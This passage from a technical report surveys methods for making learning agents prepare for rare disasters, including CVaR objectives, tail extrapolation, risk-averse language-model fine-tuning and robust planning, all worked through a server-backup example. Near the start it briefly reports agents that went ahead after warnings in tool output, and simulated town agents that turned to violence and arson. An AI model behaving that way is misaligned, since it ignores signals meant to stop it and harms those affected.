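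These failures are weak evidence about rare events, because half of the test versions contain a reason to stop. In tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, the agent had already received the warning in a tool's output in 74% of failures and went ahead anyway. Liu and colleagues also found that a model's success at completing tasks was a poor predictor of how well it would hold back. Models that perform better on long tasks may therefore still have this weakness.

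### Simulated societies and unexpected shocks

None of these simulations includes a sudden event that the agents cannot anticipate. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town that can include one, such as a shortage or an infrastructure failure that affects everyone. The residents are language-model agents with lasting memories, more than 120 tools, and a town hall where they vote on rules and shared resources.

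Akkil and colleagues did not test such shocks in their 15-day study, which compared five towns of ten agents each. The towns had the same rules and starting resources but used different models. All ten agents survived in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town and in the Gemini 3 Flash town. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, all ten died within four days, after frequent violence and arson. All the agents in the GPT-5-mini town also died, and three survived in a town that mixed all four models.

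The agents in the GPT-5-mini town must have died from running out of energy, because agents in this world die only that way or when the others vote to remove them, and these agents never cast a vote. The need for energy is constant, so they failed at an everyday task rather than at preparing for a rare event. The survivors in the other towns didn't necessarily prepare for anything either. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions of the models and show results from one typical run per town, and they warn against ranking models by these results.

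Waiting for a rare disaster to happen by chance in such simulations would be expensive. Each CivBench game cost between $31 and $229 in fees. If a disaster had a probability of 0.001 per game, Andrews and colleagues would have needed about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing one, at a cost of roughly $93,000 to $690,000. EnterpriseArena, CivBench and YC-Bench had about 111 model runs between them. At the same risk per run, the chance of even one disaster across all of them would have been only about one in ten.

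## Objectives that give weight to the worst outcomes

An agent can maximize its average over the worst episodes instead of its average over all of them. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and the designer chooses the share α of episodes that counts. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write it as

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_β dβ,

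where R is the return and q_β is its β-quantile, the value that the return falls below in a share β of episodes. The formula averages the quantiles from the very worst up to α.

In the running example, the worst 1% of unprotected episodes consists of the 0.1% with a disaster and 0.9% that are ordinary. CVaR at 1% is therefore 0.1 × (−4,990) + 0.9 × 10 = −490. With the backup, every episode returns 9, so CVaR is also 9. The backup raises the average return by 4 and CVaR by 499.

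When returns vary continuously, CVaR equals the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile, and many papers define it that way. That formula gives the wrong value for the unprotected service, which has only two possible returns. Its 1% quantile is 10, and every episode returns 10 or less, so the formula averages all episodes and gives 5, the ordinary average.

### How much extra weight to give

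| Share of episodes counted | Without the backup, loss of 5,000 | Without the backup, loss of 500 | With the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the average) | 5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Worst 10% | −40 | 5 | 9 |
| Worst 1% | −490 | −40 | 9 |
| Worst 0.1% | −4,990 | −490 | 9 |

In this example, maximizing CVaR at 1% has the same effect as multiplying the disaster's probability by 100, so underestimating that probability is less likely to change the agent's decision. A risk-neutral agent skips the backup if it estimates the probability at less than 0.0002, but an agent that maximizes CVaR at 1% still buys it at an estimate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the true value.

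The same multiplication makes the agent overpay. It buys the backup even when the loss is only 500, and when the loss is 5,000 it would pay up to 500 units for protection that saves 5 on average. At a price of 400, the protected service would lose 390 units in every episode. The agent would still prefer that to a CVaR of −490 without protection, though few operators would agree.

Mixing the average with CVaR avoids most of this problem. If the objective gives 99% of its weight to the average and 1% to CVaR, the agent will give up at most 9.95 units to avoid a 5,000-unit disaster and 0.995 units to avoid a 500-unit one. If avoiding either disaster means giving up 1 unit, the agent correctly avoids the larger one and accepts the risk of the smaller one, though the second choice is very close.

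Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, treat CVaR and such mixtures as members of one family. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the return, with weights that never increase from the worst outcomes to the best. Exponential utility works differently. It values a policy at

−(1/b) ln E[exp(−bR)],

where a larger b means more aversion to risk. With b = 0.001, the unprotected service is worth about −128 if the loss is 5,000 and 9.35 if it is 500, so the agent again chooses correctly both times. But the result depends heavily on b, and few operators could say whether theirs is 0.001 or 0.01. With b = 0.01, the agent would buy the backup against a loss of 500.

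On longer tasks, it also matters whether the agent applies the measure once to the whole episode or again at every step. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of costing 1 unit. In the worst 1% of episodes, the total cost averages about 4.4 units. An agent that considers only the worst 1% of outcomes at each step expects to lose 1 unit each time, or 100 in total. Moghimi and Ku recommend measuring risk over the whole episode. As a side effect, the agent's caution changes during the episode, and it becomes more careful after a run of good luck.

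### Batches without a disaster

All these objectives need an estimate of the worst outcomes, and the worst 1% of a 1,000-episode batch is only ten episodes. If the service runs unprotected, 37% of such batches contain no disaster. In those batches the ten worst episodes all return 10, so the agent estimates CVaR at 10 and drops the backup, since keeping it would give only 9. The estimate falls to −490 if the batch contains one disaster and to −990 if it contains two.

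The ordinary average goes wrong in the same batches, since a single disaster among 1,000 episodes is enough to lower it to 5. At this batch size, the risk-averse agent neglects the disaster as often as the risk-neutral one. CVaR helps when the record contains a disaster but fewer than there should be. Just past 5,000 episodes, learners that have seen one disaster drop the backup if they go by the average. They would keep it if they used CVaR at 1%, which they would estimate at about −90. CVaR doesn't help when the record contains no disasters, because multiplying an estimated probability of zero by 100 still gives zero. In that case, the agent needs some form of pessimism about what the data leave out.

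The standard CVaR policy gradient makes the actions in each episode whose return is at or below the batch's α-quantile less likely, in proportion to how far the return falls below that quantile.

Suppose the agent makes the backup in half of 1,000 episodes. The 1% quantile is then 9, the return of a protected episode. If no disaster occurs, no return is below 9 and the update is zero. This improves on REINFORCE, which would have moved the policy away from the backup. But if the agent makes the backup in fewer than 1% of episodes, the 1% quantile rises to 10. Protected episodes are now among the worst in the batch, so a batch without a disaster makes the backup even less likely. A batch with one disaster produces an update toward the backup that is about four times as large, so the updates still favor the backup on average.

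### Blindness to success

Training on the worst episodes also makes good strategies harder to learn. If an agent happens to find a better strategy, the episodes where it does so have high returns, so the algorithm discards them. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that under certain conditions the agent inevitably gets stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. If the worst returns are all equal, the gradient is zero, as in the batch with a 1% quantile of 9.

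A maze in Luo and Delage's experiments illustrates the problem. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 at the goal, and has at most 100 steps. The shortest route crosses a square with a very noisy reward, while a longer one avoids it. For each update, the standard method collects 20 episodes and learns only from the worst 10%, which is two episodes. Early in training, many episodes hit the step limit without reaching the goal, and their scores are similar. The worst two are probably among these, so the method discards any episode that did reach the goal. It never learned a reasonable policy in this maze.

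Greenberg and colleagues' method begins training on all the episodes and gradually narrows to the worst share that the designer cares about, so the agent can first learn what success looks like. It also samples risky conditions more often than they would naturally occur, which keeps dangers in the data while the objective still includes the better episodes. The method avoided risk better than standard ones in a maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task with rare peaks in load, including in settings where a standard method failed completely. The server task is the closest to preparedness, because spare capacity always costs something but helps only during a peak. However, the sampler needs some control over the environment's conditions, which a designer has in a simulator but usually lacks elsewhere.

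Luo and Delage learn more from the same episodes without that control. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, so they add a term that raises those quantiles directly. The combined objective has the same value as before, but the learner can calculate the new term differently, by training a network to predict, from any point in an episode, each quantile of the return still to come. Every step of every episode improves those predictions, including steps in the successful episodes that the standard method discards. In the maze, their agent quickly settled on the safe route. In a moon-landing game where one half of the ground gave a noisy reward, it was the only agent to land on the other half almost every time. Luo and Delage have not proved that the added updates lead to the best policy from any starting point, but the designer can phase them out during training.

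They compare their method with return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025. Return capping uses every episode but counts no return above a fixed cap, ideally the α-quantile of returns under the best risk-averse policy. In the running example, that policy always makes the backup, so the cap is 9. An episode with no backup and no disaster then counts as 9 instead of 10, the same as an episode with a backup. Batches without a disaster therefore favor neither choice, while batches with one favor the backup. The right cap is hard to know, however. If the designer sets it at 10, the agent again gains a unit by skipping the backup when no disaster occurs.

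*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) addresses delayed feedback. A standard way to optimize CVaR over a whole episode is to give the agent a target return and track how much it still has to earn. The agent usually receives no reward until the end, when it gets a penalty for any shortfall. The paper's method instead rewards the agent at each step for the amount by which the shortfall shrinks. With a target of 9, a service that earns 1 unit in each of ten steps would receive 1 for each of the first nine steps and 0 for the last. If a disaster struck at step five, the agent would receive the penalty at that step. The total reward differs from that of the usual version only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same.

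The change also prevents a learner whose value estimates must stay within fixed limits from settling on an estimate of zero for every situation, which would give it no basis for choosing actions. Muni and colleagues prove that their version has a single solution within such limits and that repeated updates converge to it.

These improvements make better use of episodes that the agent has already collected, which addresses only part of the problem in the backup example. The noisy square in the maze gives a random reward on every visit, and Luo and Delage count the worst 10% or 20% of episodes, so their agents encounter the danger constantly. But if the ten worst episodes in a batch of 1,000 contain no disaster, the other 990 don't either, and the agent can't learn about disasters from that batch.

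### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that flood engineers and insurers use, uses losses that are bad but not disastrous to estimate outcomes rarer than any in the record. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) apply it to training neural networks in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. They minimize the CVaR of losses at level 0.999, which corresponds to CVaR at 0.1% in this report.

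The program first chooses a threshold u, above which it treats losses as part of the tail. A low threshold leaves more losses to study, but they may not follow the pattern of the extreme ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's program tries 20 thresholds, from the 80th to the 99th percentile of losses, and uses statistical tests to pick one. If none passes, it uses the ordinary estimate of CVaR.

Next, the program takes the excess of each loss over u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. Under broad conditions, theory predicts that excesses over a high enough threshold will approximately follow this distribution. It gives the probability of an excess larger than y as

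(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the probability falls as losses grow. The program calculates both from the mean m and the standard deviation s of the excesses, using ξ = ½(1 − m²/s²) and σ = m(1 − ξ).

The fitted curve then gives an estimate of CVaR far beyond the threshold:

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (kᶻ − 1)/ξ], with z = ξ.

Here k is the share of losses above u divided by the share that CVaR averages. When ξ is zero, the estimate becomes u + σ(1 + ln k).

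Suppose 5% of losses exceed 100 units, by an average of 50, and the designer wants the average of the worst 0.1%. Then k is 50. If the excesses have a standard deviation of 50, ξ is zero and the estimate is about 346. If their standard deviation is 100, ξ is 0.375 and the estimate is about 595. The average excess is the same in both cases, but the wider spread suggests that much larger losses are possible.

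Finally, the program calculates how a small change in each network parameter would affect the estimate, then adjusts the parameters to lower the estimate. It keeps u fixed during this step because the tests that select u have no useful derivative. An earlier version by Davar and colleagues (2025) varied one parameter at a time. The network in this study has nearly 10,000 parameters, so that method would take about as many extra evaluations per update. Automatic differentiation, the standard way of training neural networks, calculates all the derivatives together.

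Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on option hedging. A share now costs 100, and the agent has sold the right to buy it for 140 in 63 trading days. Usually the price stays below 140 and the agent owes nothing. About one in 40 simulated price paths includes a sudden jump, typically upward by about half, which can make the agent owe a lot. The agent can buy or sell shares each day to offset that risk. They trained one network on the ordinary estimate of CVaR and another on the extrapolated estimate, keeping everything else the same. They tested both on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of markets in which the agent would owe most. The table shows the agent's losses after hedging, so negative numbers are gains.

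| | Ordinary paths: usual estimate | Ordinary paths: extrapolated | Extreme paths: usual estimate | Extreme paths: extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

Extrapolation reduced the mean loss in extreme markets by 43% without visibly worsening results on ordinary paths. The advantage appeared whether the networks trained on 50,000 paths or 400,000, so it is unlikely to come from one lucky training run. It barely changes the overall average because extreme markets are so rare. A saving of 7.46 on one path in 1,000 averages less than 0.01 per path.

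The result is less clear as evidence about CVaR itself. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that it does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. When they compared CVaR on validation data over four training runs per method, extrapolation improved faster and more steadily at first, but the two methods were about level after 20 of the 50 training rounds. Both findings could be true, because an agent's own worst 0.1% of results need not come from the 0.1% of markets with the largest payouts. The two test samples are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the ordinary paths should belong to the extreme group, and the conventionally trained agent should have lost more than 49 on about five of those. Yet its largest loss on ordinary paths was 50.09, and a maximum that low should occur only about 1% of the time.

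The method works only if moderate losses resemble extreme ones. The hedging simulation largely meets this condition, since its small and large jumps come from the same distribution. The running example does not meet it, because the service loses either nothing or 5,000 units, so a batch without a disaster has no moderate losses to fit. Even if the service also had small outages, those might have different causes from the disasters. A slow disk causes a loss of a few units however recent the backup is, while a destroyed disk causes a loss of thousands only if there is no backup. An agent that extrapolated from slow disks would expect the same extreme losses with and without a backup, so it would have no reason to make one.

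The method also needs losses that change smoothly with the network's parameters. This holds when the loss depends on the size of a shareholding, but a yes-or-no choice about a backup would require some modification. The formula for ξ always gives a value below ½, so the program underestimates losses with heavier tails than that. Passing the statistical tests does not rule out this error.

### Training language models on their worst answers

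In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage in which a model learns to give answers that people prefer. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and also fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue online comments without toxicity. In each round, the model writes a batch of answers and a separate model scores them. At first, training uses every answer. The program then gradually drops the best answers until it updates the model only on the worst, for example the worst 40%. Greenberg and colleagues used the same gradual schedule for the same reason, which is that the model must first train on some good answers.

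On the most negative film-review prompts, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary fine-tuning and −0.44 after risk-averse fine-tuning. Scores on the most toxic prompts also improved, from 1.69 to 2.06 on one dataset and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another. In a single run with GPT-J, which is about 50 times larger, the film-review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

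Risk-averse training moderately raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. When Chaudhary and colleagues narrowed training from the worst 40% of answers to the worst 20%, the average score rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6, but the score had made nearly all of its gain by the time training was narrowed to 30%. The average return during training was also lower than with the ordinary method, partly because the program had removed the best answers from the batches. On test prompts, the risk-averse model did at least as well as the ordinary one across the whole range, so there is no sign that the method lowered average sentiment.

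However, sentiment scores don't measure other kinds of quality. In one of the paper's examples, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues it by calling the acting fantastic and saying the reviewer would watch the film over and over. The continuation earns a good score but makes little sense as part of the review.

In Chaudhary and colleagues' work, the worst answers come mostly from difficult prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective separately for each prompt, so that it covers the worst answers a model might give to the same request. This is closer to the case of an agent that usually handles a task well but occasionally does something destructive.

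Their model also takes the risk level as an input, so an operator can adjust its caution after training. A small network converts the chosen level into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the main model. These additions make the model about 1% larger. They trained a 70-million-parameter model at five risk levels, from the worst 10% of answers to the worst 90%, and tested it at levels in between.

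On a test of harmful answers, where higher scores are safer, the adjustable model scored 8.54 on its worst 20% of answers. A model trained specifically for that level scored 8.58, and one trained on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training, scored 5.57. An untrained model with the risk level stated in its prompt scored 0.98. Training on the worst answers hardly lowered scores over a broader share of answers. Over the worst 80%, the model trained on the worst 10% even scored higher (9.14) than the one trained on the worst 90% (8.74). Results for toxicity showed the same pattern.

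Only the film-review task suggests that caution can lower scores. Over the worst 80% of answers, the most cautious model scored 0.79 and the least cautious 0.89, with standard deviations of about 0.25. The 0.89 is also doubtful, because these scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The least cautious model scored 0.29 on its worst 20% of answers, so the next 60% would have to average 1.09 for the worst 80% to average 0.89.

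This kind of training may still have drawbacks that nobody measured. Liu and colleagues scored answers for harm, toxicity or sentiment, and a model can do well on harm and toxicity by saying little of use. They acknowledge that their scoring models are imperfect substitutes for human judgment, and that they have no general rule for choosing the risk level. The lowest level they trained on was the worst 10%, which is far more common than a one-in-1,000 event. Both studies show that training can improve a model's worst answers, but neither required the model to give something up to take a precaution, so they don't show whether the training would make an agent back up a server.

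### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some training methods for language models instead reward the best outcomes. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes a common one, pass@K, in which a model makes K attempts at a problem and gets a reward of 1 if at least one is correct. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) uses max@K, a generalization by Walder and Karkhanis for rewards that vary in size. Max@K counts only the highest reward among the K attempts.

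Scoring a model on the best of several attempts suits mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check each answer and a wrong one does no harm. It also encourages the model to keep trying different approaches. But it is a bad objective for preparedness, even when the agent makes only two attempts and knows the exact probabilities. In the running example, the better of two unprotected episodes returns 10 unless a disaster occurs in both, a one-in-a-million chance. Its average is 9.995, compared with 9 for the better of two protected episodes, so the agent skips the backup. The loss from a disaster would have to exceed a million units before the backup became worthwhile.

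A related method, the risk-seeking policy gradient of Petersen and colleagues (2019), does almost the opposite of CVaR training. According to *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), it updates the policy only on episodes whose reward exceeds a chosen quantile, so training would discard every episode in which a disaster occurred.

Rewarding the best attempt can also make single attempts less reliable. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training can raise pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds, while lowering the success rate of a single attempt. The paper calls this risky wherever the first answer has to be right. It can happen even though the two measures rise and fall together for any one problem, where pass@K is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ if a single attempt succeeds with probability p.

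The conflict arises when training that helps on some problems hurts on others. With ten attempts, a small improvement on a problem that the model solves 10% of the time raises pass@K by almost four times the size of the improvement itself. The same improvement on a problem that it solves 90% of the time barely changes pass@K, because at least one of the ten attempts was already nearly certain to succeed. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems, and if the resulting changes make the model worse on easy problems, pass@K barely falls. An agent that runs a server would then get worse at the routine jobs it already does well, and it gets only one attempt at each.

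## Planning for disasters that appear in no data

Objectives such as CVaR only reweight the outcomes in the record, so they can't help a learner whose record contains no disaster. To buy the backup, such a learner has to assign some probability to an event it has never observed, and that probability must come from outside the record.

### Planning against the worst model in a set

Distributionally robust planning takes that probability from doubt about the estimate. The agent considers its estimated model of the world together with other models close to it, which form the ambiguity set 𝒫. It then looks for the policy π with the best average return under whichever of those models is worst for that policy:

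max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of E_P(R) ].

Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, treat this as a game in which the agent picks actions and "nature" picks the probabilities. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. For each situation s and action a, it finds the worst probabilities p in the set for what happens next, and then it keeps the best action:

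V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over p of Σ p(s′) V_{t+1}(s′) ].

Here r is the reward and V_t(s) is the best worst-case return from step t onward. For the recommended sets, this takes barely more computation than ordinary planning.

The recursion works when each situation and action has its own separate set of allowed probabilities, as *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) explains. But the worst case can then include the highest allowed disaster probability at every step. If that probability is 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the worst-case chance of disaster is 9.5% per episode, and the agent would give up as many as 476 units for the backup.

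### Sets bounded by KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far a model P lies from the observed frequencies P̂:

KL(P‖P̂) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/P̂(x)].

Suppose the record contains no disasters and P gives the disaster some probability q above zero. The formula divides q by zero, so the divergence is infinite and a KL set of any size leaves the disaster out. The worst case without the backup is still 10, so the agent skips the backup. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) still uses sets of this kind. But *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) points out that they can be the better choice for someone who is confident about which outcomes are possible.

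Swapping the two arguments changes the result, because KL(P̂‖P) is finite for a clean record, where it equals −ln(1 − q). The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls the resulting set a likelihood set, because it contains the models that make the observed record reasonably probable. If that means a probability of at least 5%, a clean record of 500 episodes allows any disaster probability up to about 0.006. The worst case without the backup is then about −20, so the agent buys the backup and would keep buying it until the record held about 15,000 clean unprotected episodes.

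Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that such a set lets the same amount of probability move to any outcome, however extreme. The agent would also buy the backup against a loss of 500, even though the backup isn't worth buying in that case. It would pay almost 6,000 units to protect against an imaginary loss of a million.

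### Sets bounded by Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving probability q over a distance d takes q × d of work. The designer chooses the distance between any two outcomes. If the disaster is a distance d from the ordinary outcome, a set of radius ε allows a disaster probability of up to ε/d, and the worst case without the backup is 10 − 5,000ε/d.

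| Set around a clean record of 500 episodes | Highest disaster probability | Worst case without the backup | Choice if the loss is 5,000 | Choice if the loss is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, any radius | 0 | 10 | Skip | Skip |
| Likelihood set, 5% | 0.006 | −20 | Buy | Buy |
| Wasserstein, ε = 0.001, d = 1 | 0.001 | 5 | Buy | Skip |
| Wasserstein, ε = 0.001, d = 10 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | Skip | Skip |

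Only the third set gives the right answer for both losses, and it does so because its allowance happens to equal the true probability.

A distance that looks natural can also make the agent ignore how large a disaster is. If the designer measures distance by the difference in return, a disaster that lowers the return by 5,000 is 5,000 away and one that lowers it by 500 is 500 away. The size of the loss then cancels out, so the worst case is 10 − ε for both, and the agent buys the backup against both disasters or against neither.

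Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2020), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, tested these choices on a small supply network in which three intermediate nodes could fail and each unit of unmet demand carried a penalty of 1,000. Planning from observed frequencies needed at least 1,000 samples to come within 5% of the best plan. A robust plan that used a Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.001, and measured distance by how many nodes differed, did much better with less data. When they treated all failures as equally distant, the robust plan did no better than the one based on observed frequencies, because it was based only on past events and the single worst case.

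Subramanyam and colleagues also prove how large the radius must be to contain the true distribution at a chosen confidence level. For two outcomes at distance 1 and 500 episodes, their formula gives a radius of 0.12 at 95% confidence. The agent would then have to allow for a disaster in one episode out of eight, and it would give up more than 600 units for the backup. They mention cross-validation as a way to find a smaller radius, by trying several and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. That can't work here, because if the held-out episodes contain no disaster either, the radius that does best on them is small enough for the agent to skip the backup.

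### Knowing that a disaster is possible but not how to act in it

Adding a disaster to the set does not teach the agent how to respond to it. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem the curse of support shift. Its example has a good state and a bad one. In training, the agent starts in the good state and never leaves it. In the worst model of the set, the agent falls into the bad state with a small probability, and one of two actions there gives it a better chance of getting out. Training provides no information about which action that is, so no algorithm can reliably learn the best robust policy, however many episodes it runs. Even if the agent had a tiny chance of falling during training, it would need a huge number of episodes to learn anything about the bad state.

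The problem disappears if nothing the agent does in the bad state can help. Lu and colleagues prove that learning is feasible under an assumption of that kind. The problem also disappears if the trainer can put the agent directly into the bad state, which is one reason to generate disasters for training. Deciding whether to make a backup doesn't raise the problem, because the example specifies the loss with and without one. But an agent that has never seen a failed server may do badly at restoring a real service from a backup.

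### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the set of world models from beliefs instead of distances. Their agent starts with a prior probability for every world model on a list, which can include every world that a computer program could simulate. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

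Suppose the agent considers only two worlds, one where the server never fails and one where it fails at a rate of 0.001. The agent starts by giving the second world a probability of 5%, which falls to 3.1% after 500 clean episodes. With β at 0.95, the first world alone has enough probability to make up the set, so the agent skips the backup. With β at 0.99, the set includes both worlds. The agent would get 5 in the worst case without the backup and a certain 9 with it, so it buys the backup. An agent that averaged over its beliefs would expect to lose only 0.15 units without the backup and would skip it.

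Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it defer to a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the return the mentor would get. It defers if this return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case return is zero, the lowest possible. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that the probability of deferring falls toward zero.

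Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world μ. The proof imagines a copy of the true world in which all reward stops forever once E happens, and c_E is the prior probability of that copy divided by w(μ). Until E happens, the two worlds produce identical observations, so no evidence can make the copy less credible relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the set. The agent then expects nothing from causing E, so it does something else or defers. Nobody has to describe E in advance.

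The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period of mentor-led actions could first raise the agent's belief in the true world. The theorem also assumes that the true world is on the list. If the list is broad, no practical method can compute the agent's beliefs. The performance results hold only in the limit, and there is no estimate of how long the agent takes to approach it.

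The larger gap for preparedness is that the theorem covers only events the agent's own actions cause, not a disk that fails by itself. This kind of pessimism preserves existing habits, good or bad, so its effect on the backup depends on the agent's history. If the mentor has always made backups, running without one would be unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do it. But if all 500 past runs were unprotected, making the first backup would be unprecedented, and the agent will probably leave it to the mentor.

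Later work has focused on the mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either keep asking for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, but that it can do better if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward. In their example, an agent chooses between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and can't tell which is which without help or prior knowledge. Their agent asks the mentor in unfamiliar situations and reuses the answers in similar ones. They prove that its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero. Unlike Cohen and Hutter,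 they start the agent and the mentor from the same point, so an early irreversible mistake counts against the agent permanently.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If n numbers describe a situation, the total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers, ignoring constants, a million steps would reduce the average shortfall per step by slightly less than half.

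In the running example, the 501st quiet episode looks like the 500 before it, so nothing prompts the agent to ask the mentor. The agent would make backups because the mentor made one when the agent first asked. If the mentor never made backups, the agent would learn to skip them, and its measured shortfall would be zero.

### Where the missing probability can come from

A designer can also supply knowledge as numbers instead of through a mentor's actions. Nilim and El Ghaoui allow a prior that acts like imaginary observations added to the real counts. Suppose engineers think their experience with similar servers is equivalent to seeing one failure in 1,000 runs. After 500 real episodes without a failure, the estimate becomes one in 1,500. The expected loss is then 3.3 units if a disaster causes a loss of 5,000 and 0.33 if it causes a loss of 500, so the agent makes the right choice both times.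 The imaginary failure also fixes the KL set, because the formula no longer divides by zero. With a radius of 0.001, the set now allows disaster probabilities up to about 0.0021.

The prior has to be roughly right. If the engineers had estimated from experience that one run in 10,000 fails, the expected loss would be about 0.5 units, and the agent would skip the backup.

Planners can use a physical model to estimate a disaster's probability from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to measure. Suppose the service has two power supplies, each of which fails in 3% of episodes, and a disaster happens only when both fail. A record of 500 episodes would show about 15 failures of each supply and quite possibly no double failure. If the failures are independent, the probability of a double failure is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009, which is close to the true rate in the running example. But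 Subramanyam and colleagues warn that failures in real networks are unlikely to be independent, since one broken power line can overload the next. If the two supplies always failed together, the probability would be 3%.

Engineers could use a language model to supply the imaginary counts, based on the text about server failures in its training data, or to list dangers they forgot. Its numbers need checking because Yamin and colleagues found that small models changed their stated probabilities when shown the payoffs. Giving the model's estimate the weight of 1,000 runs rather than 100,000 would at least let engineers correct it fairly soon with real records.

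### The objection from too many disasters

If an agent can assign probability to events it has never observed, it is hard to say where it should stop. A network with 30 parts that can fail has more than a billion combinations of failures, even counting only the kinds of failure somebody thought to list. The service earns 10 units per episode, so eleven precautions at 1 unit each would put it at a loss. Designers can't use the record to choose which ten to keep, because it contains none of the disasters. The choice depends on the radius, the distance or the prior, and two careful designers with the same data can reach opposite decisions, as the table above shows.

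A precaution can also look dangerous to the agent. For example, backup software might corrupt the live database. If the agent has never run with the backup software, a likelihood set puts no limit on how often that happens, so the agent would reject the backup as the more dangerous choice.

Limiting the total amount of pessimism can lead an agent to skip worthwhile precautions when there are many possible disasters. Suppose six different disasters could each cause a loss of 5,000, each lies at distance 1, and each has its own 1-unit precaution. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.001, the worst-case average return with no precautions is 5, because all the available probability goes to one disaster. Buying all six precautions leaves 4, and buying only some leaves 4 or less, because the probability moves to a disaster that remains uncovered. The agent therefore buys none. If each disaster really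 had a probability of 0.001, the average return would be −20 with no precautions, compared with 4 with all six.

The objection seems correct about the choice of set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein radius of zero means trusting the record completely, while a large enough radius means planning for the worst possible outcome. No calculation on a record without disasters can pick the right radius between these extremes, but a designer can base the set on knowledge of the system. Gao and Kleywegt argue that the set should suit the application, and Subramanyam and colleagues want rarer events to lie farther from normal operation. This still requires judgment, but it expresses that judgment in numbers that other engineers can challenge. The numbers can be rough, since the backup is worthwhile even at a fifth of the true disaster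 rate.

### Reserves, options and antifragility

The number of possible disasters matters less when one precaution covers many of them. Suppose 20 causes, such as fire, theft and a mistaken deletion, could each destroy the data with a probability of 0.00005, for a loss of 5,000 units. A backup uses 1 unit and protects against all 20, so it saves 5 units on average. An agent that considered each cause alone would expect the backup to save only 0.25 units and would not make one. The designer only needs to estimate the probability that anything destroys the data, including causes nobody has listed.

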